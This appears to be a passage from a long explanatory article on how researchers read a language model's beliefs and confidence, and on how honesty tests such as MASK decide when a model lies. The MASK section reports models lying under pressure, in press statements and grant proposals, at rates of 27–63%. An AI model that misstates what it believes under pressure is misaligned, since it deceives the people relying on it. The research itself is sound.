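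When a story described a random choice between two equally likely options, the base models' completions missed the correct probability of 0.50 by 0.32 to 0.46. An error of 0.32 means giving one option 0.82 and the other 0.18. The models usually favoured the first option. But when asked for the odds, all but one of the tuned models gave exactly the right answer.

Other problems reversed the result, as these figures for Llama-3-70B show.

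| Problem | Completion: largest error on any outcome | Multiple choice: probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair choice between two options | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Number of heads from three coins | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Total of two four-sided dice | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Die roll known to be even and above two | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The two columns use different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap, but the direction of the gap depends on the problem. In the last row, the story says the roll was even and above two. The model's completion gives little probability to the excluded numbers, but its multiple-choice answer is wrong. Ten of the eleven models in that comparison gave a wrong answer with a probability of at least 0.95.

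Predicting which option a story will name is a different task from judging the odds, so for the fair choice it is hard to accept Mondal and colleagues' description of the completion probabilities as the model's exact beliefs. A person who knows that a coin is fair may still call heads every time. If stories about random choices tend to name the first option, a good predictor of text should favour it too, even if it represents the odds as equal. Wording can have a similar effect. Llama-3-70B strongly favoured "Left" over "Right" when the story listed "Left" first, and this tendency didn't fully reverse when the order changed.

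The completion bias still affects what a model does. A program that used Llama-3-70B to make fair random choices between two options would get very lopsided results, whatever the model answered when asked about the odds.

### Asking whether an answer is true

P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, avoids some problems with scoring answers as continuations. It doesn't penalize long answers or divide probability among different wordings of the same answer, because it scores only the verdict token.

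Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on their models' own answers in trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and a task that asks for the last word of a passage. These models, developed at Anthropic, had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and most had no tuning for conversation. They judged P(True) partly by its calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Answers with a P(True) of 0.80 should be right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

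calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose half the answers have an average confidence of 0.90 and 80% of them are right, while the other half have an average confidence of 0.60 and 60% of them are right. The calibration error is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. The examples helped calibration more than they helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Models had more trouble judging their own answers than judging other statements, because they tended to find their own samples plausible. Showing a model several of its samples before asking about one of them improved its judgement. Most measures also improved with model size.

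These models were also well calibrated on questions with lettered options, and their calibration improved with size and with worked examples. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) had found that the answer probabilities of the earlier models T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated.

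P(True) is the model's assessment of whether an answer is correct, not a report about its own state of mind. Kadavath and colleagues point out that their models couldn't distinguish text they had written from text that someone else had supplied, so the model evaluates its own answer as it would anyone else's. This is useful for an honesty test because a tester can measure P(True) for any sentence, including one from the hotel's advertising copy. It also means that a high P(True) for "Sydney" could reflect the same popular misconception that made the model write "Sydney".

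### Why tuned models write better confidence figures than they compute

Most people use models that developers have tuned on human preferences, and tuning can change which readout is best calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. Stated confidence, the figure a model writes when asked how sure it is, was typically better calibrated than the model's token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

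The objectives used in training suggest why. A base model learns by minimizing the negative log probability of the text it sees. Suppose that 70% of the relevant texts continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Statisticians call this a proper loss, because the best strategy is to match the true frequencies. Preference tuning instead rewards the replies that people prefer. If a reply naming Canberra earns more than one naming Sydney, the average reward keeps rising until p reaches 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which stops p short of 1 but leaves it above 0.7.

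Tuning can therefore sharpen the probabilities without teaching the model anything about Australia. If it in effect cubes and rescales them, 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.93 and 0.07. Canberra is still first, so the greedy answer is the same. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, its calibration error rises from zero to 0.23. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 3 would undo the change exactly.

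*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this explanation on three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one tuned on example replies, and one also tuned with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training on preferences. The first two, which were trained with proper losses, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. OpenAI's 2023 calibration curves for GPT-4 likewise showed good calibration before tuning and worse calibration afterwards.

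If tuning only sharpened a model's probabilities, a single temperature adjustment should restore their calibration. This largely worked for Kadavath and colleagues' tuned models on several tests, but only partly in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). There, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned with DPO had a calibration error of 0.195, which fell to 0.113 with a temperature adjustment and to 0.024 with further training aimed at calibration. Tuning had apparently changed that model's probabilities unevenly, so a single adjustment couldn't correct them all.

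Another method uses an untuned model as a guide and needs no answer key. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% using Google's much smaller Gemma-3-12B. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on examples and preferences, the error fell from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical questions.

How well token probabilities track accuracy also varies between commercial models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured the probability that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their chosen options on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. A tester could therefore reasonably treat 0.96 as near-certain knowledge in GPT-4 but not in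 GPT-3.5.

### Newer comparisons

Tian and colleagues' result doesn't show that stated confidence is the better measure for every purpose. A model that wrote "70%" after every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence wouldn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures how well a score separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so the constant "70%" gets 0.5.

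By this measure, token probabilities did better in Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*. They read the first token that carries part of the answer, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". This avoids the mistake of scoring "Sure" as if it were an answer. They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute

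confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 100, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and log 100 when all 100 are equally likely. The resulting confidence isn't the probability that the answer is right. If the model splits its probability evenly between the first tokens of "Canberra" and "Sydney", the confidence is still 0.85, because the other 98 tokens have none. With a split of 0.80 to 0.20, it is 0.89.

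Gabriel and Wang compared this score with stated confidence and with semantic agreement. For semantic agreement, they sampled ten more answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how many matched the original answer. They asked three models 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, without giving them any documents to consult. The table shows the AUROC of each score.

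| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | Semantic agreement | First answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
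| Average | | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

The first answer token did far better than stated confidence in four of the six rows. On TriviaQA, it was only slightly ahead for Mistral and almost level for Qwen. Its lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six rows, but it needed one generated answer instead of eleven. The first-token and semantic agreement scores were moderately to strongly correlated, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. Much of the uncertainty that repeated sampling reveals was apparently already present when the model began its answer.

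These results come from small models released in 2024, and Gabriel and Wang didn't test P(True). They also don't expect their score to catch confident falsehoods. A model that gives nearly all its probability to the start of a popular misconception will score close to 1. The score can also miss real uncertainty, for example if a model's probability is split between two presidents called John, because both answers start with the same name.

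*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* made a similar comparison on a much larger scale, though on a matter of judgement instead of fact. It had GPT-4o-mini grade 96,800 journal articles from their titles and abstracts. In one condition, the model gave a single grade, and the researchers averaged the possible grades weighted by their token probabilities. In the other, the model wrote the percentage chance that the article belonged in each grade. The human grades for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers compared the model's scores for each article with the average grade of the department that submitted it.

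Averaging by token probability slightly improved the correlation with the departmental grades over the standard method, while the written percentages made it much worse. More than half of the replies gave the same percentages for grades 1* to 4* (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%). When the researchers asked for a single grade on the articles that received those percentages, the model gave 3* more than 90% of the time. The researchers had asked about the article's quality, not the model's own likely reply, so this mismatch isn't necessarily a false report. But percentages repeated for so many different articles can't contain much information about any of them.

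Newer models' written figures can also be poor. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.33 on edited, humorous headlines and 0.62 on ratings of one dimension of emotion in text. GPT-5-nano's errors were 0.27 and 0.45. These are again rating tasks, and no one appears to have repeated Tian and colleagues' comparison on factual questions with the leading models of 2026. Doing so would be difficult with services that withhold token probabilities.

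### Calibration and belief

Good calibration helps someone running an honesty test decide whether a model has an answer at all. If answers with a probability above 0.90 are nearly always right, the tester can reasonably set aside the rest as possible guesses. With a poorly calibrated readout, the same threshold would include many questions on which the model had no firm answer, and if the model later changed its answer, that could look like a lie.

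But calibration is measured over a whole set of answers, while an honesty test requires knowing what the model believes on each question. A readout that assigns 0.80 to each of a hundred answers is perfectly calibrated if eighty are right, even if the model was certain of some of the false answers and unsure of many of the true ones.

A readout can be well calibrated even when the model's answers are no better than guesses. In one experiment from *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, training a model only to reduce its calibration error pushed it towards random guessing, so that it was right 25% of the time with a calibration error near zero. In the study of rating tasks, a statistical correction cut GPT-5-nano's calibration error on the headlines from 0.27 to 0.008. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was still 0.233, close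 to the 0.25 it would have scored by writing "50%" every time.

Such corrections also change the readout without changing the model. The tester checks the model's answers against an answer key, finds that those given with 0.93 confidence are right 70% of the time, and replaces 0.93 with 0.70. The new number is a better estimate of how likely an answer is to be true, but the procedure doesn't show that the model was 70% confident in it all along. How the model acts on the answer would be more direct evidence of how confident it was.

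Treating the best-calibrated readout as the model's belief assumes that the model is about as confident as its accuracy justifies. People's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Someone who is certain that a broken mirror brings bad luck is badly calibrated, but an accurate description of their belief would include that certainty. If a model held the same superstition just as firmly, a readout corrected to match its accuracy would wrongly make the model look unsure.

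## What would make a readout count as a belief

Accuracy and calibration can't show which readout gives a model's belief, because a model can believe something false. Choosing a readout therefore requires an account of what a belief is. One view identifies a model's belief with its probabilities, and another with its written answer. A behavioural view holds that a belief is whatever guides a model's behaviour across different settings, so a readout counts as a belief only if it predicts what the model does. Sceptics think no current readout justifies saying what a model believes.

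### The case for the probabilities

Suppose two models both write "Canberra" under greedy decoding, but one gives it a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.51, with 0.49 on "Sydney". With random sampling, the second model would write "Sydney" on nearly half its runs, and a misleading hint would probably change its answer. If beliefs come in degrees (which philosophers call credences), as decision theory assumes, a readout that keeps the degrees should be better than one that discards them.

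The best objection to treating token probabilities as degrees of belief is that they measure how likely each token is to come next, and a model can be sure of a fact but unsure how to phrase it. For example, Llama-3-70B favored some outcomes over others when completing stories about a fair choice, but it gave the right odds when asked, so its completions may only have reflected how such stories go. Hu and Levy's argument that string probabilities reflect a model's competence has the same weakness outside grammar.

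Philosophers also disagree about what a credence is in people. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that a credence is a thought about how probable the evidence makes a claim. He is answering the objection that you might be about 50% confident in a claim while knowing that the evidence doesn't make it about 50% probable. This could happen if you knew that a sealed envelope held either strong evidence for the claim or strong evidence against it, but not which. If Lennertz is right, "I'm 80% sure" at least has the right subject matter for a credence, because it is about probability, while a probability of 0.80 on the token "Canberra" is not a thought about anything. But a model can write "I'm 80% sure" without the sentence reflecting any state of the model.

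### The case for the written answer

A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose acts on the reply and never sees the second most probable token. Honesty tests also apply to the reply, because it is what the model asserts.

The written answer has another advantage when the model reasons first. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that a model answering immediately typically draws on human answers in its training text rather than weighing evidence. The answers it draws on fit the context and resemble the sources that led to true answers during later training. If the model writes out its reasoning, those steps are more likely to determine the answer. A letter probability measured before the reasoning would then miss whatever the model works out.

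If a model believes whatever it asserts, it can never lie. A model that writes in a hotel's advertising copy that Sydney is the capital of Australia would believe it while writing, then believe that the capital is Canberra when a tester asks plainly. To avoid this, someone who treats written answers as beliefs has to count only some of them, such as replies to neutral questions. That restriction is sensible, but it means that something other than being written makes an answer a belief. The obvious reason to prefer neutral replies is that they better predict what the model will say and do elsewhere, which is the test the behavioural view uses.

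### Keeling and Street's doubts about every readout

The most detailed sceptical argument is in Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). They first argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean it literally. These attributions can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, they argue, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not only in claims about which token comes next. Many researchers also want to train models to be honest about their own confidence, which presupposes that the models have some.

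Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences. Credences might best explain abilities such as finding a route through a simulated space, but statistical patterns in language might explain them instead. Probes can predict from a network's activations whether a statement is true, so the information is present, but the model may not hold it as a belief. A probe could in principle be detecting desires that happen to correlate with the truth.

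Their main argument is that the usual methods could fail even if credences exist. They assume that a model's stated confidence directly reveals its credence only if some mechanism makes the model write the figure it holds. But the sampler chooses among several figures the model could have written, so whether the written figure matches its credence depends partly on chance.

This is the weakest of their arguments. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, and a little random variation doesn't make a measurement useless. Keeling and Street point out that people's reports of their confidence probably vary too. They also accept that if a model writes figures between 93% and 97% on nearly all of 100 runs, a tester could plausibly infer a credence of around 95%.

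That inference relies on the distribution of answers over many runs, and the same method works without asking for a figure. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 runs out of 100, a researcher might infer that it is 95% confident. The argument against this goes as follows:

1. How often an answer appears depends on the model's probabilities, but also on the temperature and sampling method that the user chooses.
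2. If the model has a credence, it is encoded in the model's weights, which the user's settings don't change.
3. Frequencies collected under arbitrary settings can therefore misrepresent the credence.
4. The user can remove this distortion by setting the temperature to 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full distribution.
5. Even then, nobody has explained why the frequencies should match the credence.

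To see the size of the distortion, suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1, with each name a single token. The table shows how many times each answer would appear in 100 runs, on average.

| Sampling settings | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, full distribution | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.5, full distribution | 78 | 20 | 2 |
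| Temperature 1, two most probable tokens only (top-k) | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, fewest tokens that together exceed 0.5 (top-p) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth step is weaker for tuned models. In the earlier example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 before preference tuning and 0.93 afterwards, both at a temperature of 1. Using the training temperature is a principled way to sample from each model, but it doesn't show whether tuning changed the model's confidence or only how it answers.

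Keeling and Street argue against using output probabilities to measure credences. Probabilities attach to tokens while credences attach to propositions, so a researcher needs a principle for converting one to the other. They try three such principles. Suppose a model is asked "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "Absolutely" 0.05, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.20, "Unsure" 0.06 and irrelevant tokens 0.04.

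| Principle | Calculation | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.55 | Ignores other ways to say yes |
| Additive: all the ways to say yes | 0.55 + 0.05 | 0.60 | Yes and no answers together don't sum to 1 |
| Normalized: yes as a share of yes and no | 0.60 ÷ 0.70 | 0.86 | Ignores "Probably" and "Unsure" |

The normalized principle leaves out tokens that don't express an attitude to the question. "Probably" does express one, so there is no good reason to leave it out. But including it is difficult because the word itself conveys a degree of confidence, and the model also gives the word a probability. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "Probably" into one number.

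Rewording causes a separate problem because a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" A principle that uses only one of these prompts favors it arbitrarily. A tester could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street say that this would also need an independent reason to think the average reflects a credence.

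These arguments refute the three principles, each of which sets a credence equal to a formula. But a readout can be evidence of belief without equalling a credence, for example when a prompt permits only "yes" or "no" and nearly all the probability falls on those words, leaving little for answers such as "Probably". Keeling and Street also ask for a mechanism that links readout to belief. However, people used thermometers long before they understood heat, because the readings agreed with one another and predicted when water would freeze. Readouts could come to be trusted in the same way, although a sceptic can fairly reply that someone has to do those checks.

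### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose conditions a readout should meet to count as a belief. They first answer the objection that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts text. They say this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, not for true beliefs, but humans still keep track of many truths because doing so helps. A model trained to predict text might keep track of truths for the same reason.

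In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs", Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. An experimenter can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one will win them a dollar if it happens. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't be paid and may not care about money. They propose looking instead for an internal representation of truth, usually with a probe, and set four criteria for calling it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Option probabilities and written answers are outputs, so applying the criteria to them goes beyond what Herrmann and Levinstein intended, but it shows what each readout lacks.

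Accuracy means that the representation should be right on questions where the answer is settled and the model should know it. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy on every subject, so a tester can validate a readout on easy questions and then use it on others. This partly avoids a problem with choosing the most accurate readout, which can lead the tester to credit a model with knowledge it lacks. Letter scoring can fail even on easy questions, as it did with Gemma-2-9B on simple science questions before researchers supplied the opening of its reply. Written answers usually do well on easy questions, unless the model refuses.

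A probe can also do well on easy statements without tracking truth in general. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

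A coherent representation obeys the rules of logic and probability, gives the same result when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and works for combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Option probabilities that sum to one aren't evidence of coherence, because the researcher rescales them to do so. Measuring P(True) separately for a sentence and its negation is more informative. Values of 0.9 and 0.4 would be incoherent, since they sum to 1.3. Typos in the question usually changed written answers less than first-token choices, which suggests that written answers are more consistent under rewording. Coherence isn't enough to make a readout a belief, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of truth.

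Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects. String probability does poorly, since it identifies the grammatical sentence in a matched pair but can be higher for a popular superstition than for a fact. Written answers to plain questions cover more subjects, though a model may refuse a whole topic, as the smallest Llama 2 did with moral scenarios. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, and acknowledge weak evidence that models lack a single internal representation of truth.

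The criterion of use requires that the model draw on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper or an apple. If researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

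Neither readout can pass that test directly. The sampler picks a token from the next-token distribution, and the network's later steps receive that token but not the distribution. A written answer stays in the conversation and influences what follows, but it has no effect on a new conversation. If an honesty test elicits the belief in one conversation and the statement in another, either readout can at best indicate some internal state that affects both.

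### Belief as a guide to behaviour

The behavioural view judges whether a model believes a claim mainly by whether its behaviour shows that it uses the claim. Someone who says that a bridge is safe but always takes the long way round probably doesn't believe that it is. This standard doesn't favour any readout in advance, and it allows for false beliefs, because a mistaken model will act on its mistake.

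Behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs, but would behave differently. When a model acts against its apparent belief, a tester can always suppose that it has some unusual goal. A test is therefore informative only if it fixes the goal or works for any goal.

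*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used behaviour as a readout, measuring confidence partly by whether a model keeps its answer. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether other confidence readouts predict what models do. They read confidence from the rescaled probabilities of "T" and "F", from a number the model wrote, or from the share of 100 sampled answers that matched its greedy answer. The seven models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families.

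**Bets.** The researchers gave the models 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured their confidence in each outcome. They then showed them market odds and asked them to bet up to $100 in line with their beliefs. The instructions fixed the goal. With a linear utility function, the best strategy is to stake everything on the underpriced side. With a logarithmic one, if q is the model's probability for the side it bets on and m is the market's, the best stake is

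share of capital = (q − m) ÷ (1 − m)

If the market gives a fair coin a 0.25 chance of heads, a model should bet (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or a third of its money, on heads. Every model except Gemma chose the right side in this warm-up.

On the real questions, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side implied by its measured confidence, and the GPT models often bet against that side on most questions. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best stake than if they had never bet. Yet each model chose the same side under both goals about 90% of the time, so the bets weren't random.

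The result is bad for the readouts as predictors, but it doesn't prove that the models bet against their beliefs. The betting prompt told them to form an estimate and let them reason, whereas the T/F probabilities came from a one-letter reply. The models may simply have reached a different estimate when they bet. They may also have misunderstood betting. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet against it if the market says 70%, but might bet on it because it will probably happen. The coin warm-up couldn't detect this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. (The warm-up prompt also contained an error. One of its examples recommends a stake of $13.30 where the formula gives $40, which could have affected the size of some bets.)

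In the second test, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A score of 1 means the model never searched more as its confidence rose, and 0 means no relationship. Most scores were moderately positive, but they were close to 0 for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's T/F probabilities.

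**Challenges.** In the third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it kept the answer. The scores are calculated the same way. The table gives averages over four question sets, covering code, facts, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Model | T/F probability | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | not tested |
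| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.585 |

Llama's average combines very different scores. Its T/F probability scored 0.988 on mathematics and −0.891 on factual questions, where Llama gave up the answers it had rated most likely to be true more often than its other answers. Its repeated answers scored 0.636 on the same factual questions.

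Pal and colleagues report average consistency of 0.614 for repeated answers, 0.472 for T/F probabilities and 0.361 for stated confidence. These averages come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the readouts. Only the user-challenge test on the three open models compares repeated answers with T/F probabilities directly, and there the averages are 0.614 and 0.407. This is only slight evidence that repeated answers are more consistent, because the test covers just three models and T/F probabilities were more consistent in one of them.

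A well-calibrated model didn't necessarily act on its confidence. Across the tests, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with accuracy or forecasting skill, though at most seven models contributed to each figure. Asking for confidence could also change the behaviour. When the researchers told the open models to end their replies with a confidence percentage, the score for repeated answers in the user-challenge test rose by 0.192 on average, while the score for T/F probabilities rose by 0.009.

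Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for their results and think both are probably true to some extent. The readouts may miss the confidence that models act on, or models may have no fixed confidence.

### Diagnoses without assumed goals

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) designed tests that don't require knowing a model's goal. They gave models patient descriptions and asked for the probability of a condition, such as structural heart disease. In a separate conversation, the same model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 with either minimal or high reasoning. Each worked on four medical problems, with 200 cases per problem and five repetitions.

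The central test asks whether the stated probability contains everything about the disease that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives two patients a probability of 0.30, but only one of them is ill. If 0.30 is really its belief about both, it should be equally likely to diagnose either:

P(decision | stated probability, true condition) = P(decision | stated probability)

This holds however the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. If it diagnoses ill patients more often than healthy ones, its decisions must reflect information that the stated probability left out.

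All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed this test in its strict statistical form. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained a program to predict each decision from the stated probability, then checked how much knowing the true condition improved its predictions. The improvement was 22.8% for DeepSeek on fever in children. For GPT-5 on heart disease, it was 16.4% with minimal reasoning but 4.2% with high reasoning. In several cases it was close to zero. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't change the outcome of the strict test.

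Random variation could explain some of these failures. When the researchers repeated the same request, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. If a model's decisions reflect a stable confidence of 0.40 but it writes 0.30, the test will count the difference as withheld information. Averaging several reports before the test, as Keeling and Street suggest for stated confidence, would reduce this problem.

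Yamin and colleagues also gave the program the full patient description, and the true condition still significantly improved its predictions in 12 of the 16 tests. They take this as further evidence that the model's decisions are inconsistent with its beliefs. But the model was given only the description, so the true condition shouldn't help a program that has fully learned how the model uses the description. The remaining improvement probably reflects the program's limits or chance patterns in 200 cases.

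Another test checks whether a model becomes more likely to diagnose a condition, rather than rule it out, as its stated probability rises. Fifteen of the 16 cases showed no significant violations, but for Llama on diabetes, half the comparisons went the wrong way. Decisions to defer followed the expected order less consistently, with violations in up to a third of comparisons. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations for any pair of decisions.

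The researchers also told models that the probabilities would be scored by a particular rule, which shouldn't change a belief. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the probabilities changed about as much as they did between identical requests. Llama's changed by about 0.22, more than twice its usual variation. In a study that Yamin and colleagues cite, over half the human subjects failed a similar test.

The last test checks only whether a model's probabilities are coherent. If a model assigns a 0.40 probability that a patient smokes, a 0.50 probability of disease if the patient smokes and a 0.20 probability if not, its overall probability of disease should be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.32. The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The models that did best on the decision tests didn't consistently do best here,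 so a readout can meet the criterion of use fairly well and still do badly on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how to weigh the criteria against each other.

These tests can show that a stated probability isn't a rational agent's belief, but passing them doesn't prove that it is. A model that chose both its diagnoses and its probabilities at random would pass the central test. Even so, the results count against complete scepticism, because stated probabilities predicted many of the models' diagnoses and in some cases contained nearly all the relevant information. The sceptics are right that this has to be checked separately for each model and task.

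### Readouts the action tests left out

| Test | Option probability | Stated confidence | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searches | Yes | Yes | No |
| User challenges | Yes | No | Open models only |
| Diagnoses | No | Yes | No |

The option probabilities in these tests were for "T" and "F", so the results don't cover letter scoring with options A to D. Neither study tested the string probabilities of rival statements. Yamin and colleagues say their method works with any readout, so a researcher could use it to compare token probabilities with stated confidence on the same diagnoses.

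Neither study tested the single written answer as a predictor of later decisions. Researchers could test this by finding questions on which a model's most probable option differs from its written answer, then giving the model a task in another conversation where the two would lead to different choices. For example, if a model gave the highest probability to the letter for Sydney but wrote "Canberra", they could ask it to book a flight for someone visiting the Australian parliament.

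## How honesty tests fix the belief, and what changes with the readout

Designers of honesty tests have had to choose a readout without results from the kind of experiment just described. Their choice determines which statements count as lies, and sometimes whether the test can detect any lies.

### Written answers in MASK

MASK contains 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. Ren and colleagues also ask about the same proposition three times without pressure, in separate prompts. If the proposition has only two possible answers, they add two indirect questions.

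Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive, as long as that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. This resembles the behavioural view, except that the only behaviour that counts is answering more questions. Because the test collects the belief and the statement in different conversations, a pressure prompt that changed the model's mind would make a sincere statement look like a lie. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claim, for example, that new evidence supports the false answer.

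Another language model, the judge, reads each reply and records the answer it asserts, if any. The judge treats "some people say" as asserting nothing and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite claim. A program then compares the recorded answer with the tested model's belief. On a sample of 150 examples, hand labelling gave the same final result as the automated procedure 86.4% of the time.

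When a model's unpressured answers conflict, or it doesn't know the answer, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and don't count a lie. How well this rule screens out guesses depends on the number of questions. If a model gives one of two answers with probability p each time, and its replies are independent, the chance that all n replies agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that guesses at random gives three matching answers a quarter of the time, but five matching answers one time in sixteen. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time gives three matching answers in 73% of cases and five in 59%. Extra questions therefore remove more guesses, but also more answers that the model gives fairly consistently. In practice a model's replies are unlikely to be independent, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

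The main score, P(Lie), is the share of all examples on which the model lies. Among the ten models in the published ranking, it ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of them was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's examples ended in evasion or "no belief". These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe current models.

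Ren and colleagues also found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The "no belief" rule could explain part of the drop in honesty scores, because a model that doesn't know the poverty rate can't lie about it. Suppose a small model has beliefs on 50 of 100 examples and lies on 20, while a large one has beliefs on 90 and lies on 36. Their P(Lie) scores are 20% and 36%, but both lie on 40% of the examples where they have a belief.

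### One statement with two verdicts

Changing the readout can reverse the verdict on a statement. Suppose a model has written in a hotel's advertising copy that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A tester asks it neutrally to choose between A (Sydney) and B (Canberra). The model's first token is "The" with probability 0.92, "A" with 0.05 and "B" with 0.03. After "The", it goes on to choose Canberra 97% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

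| Readout | Result | Belief | Verdict on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
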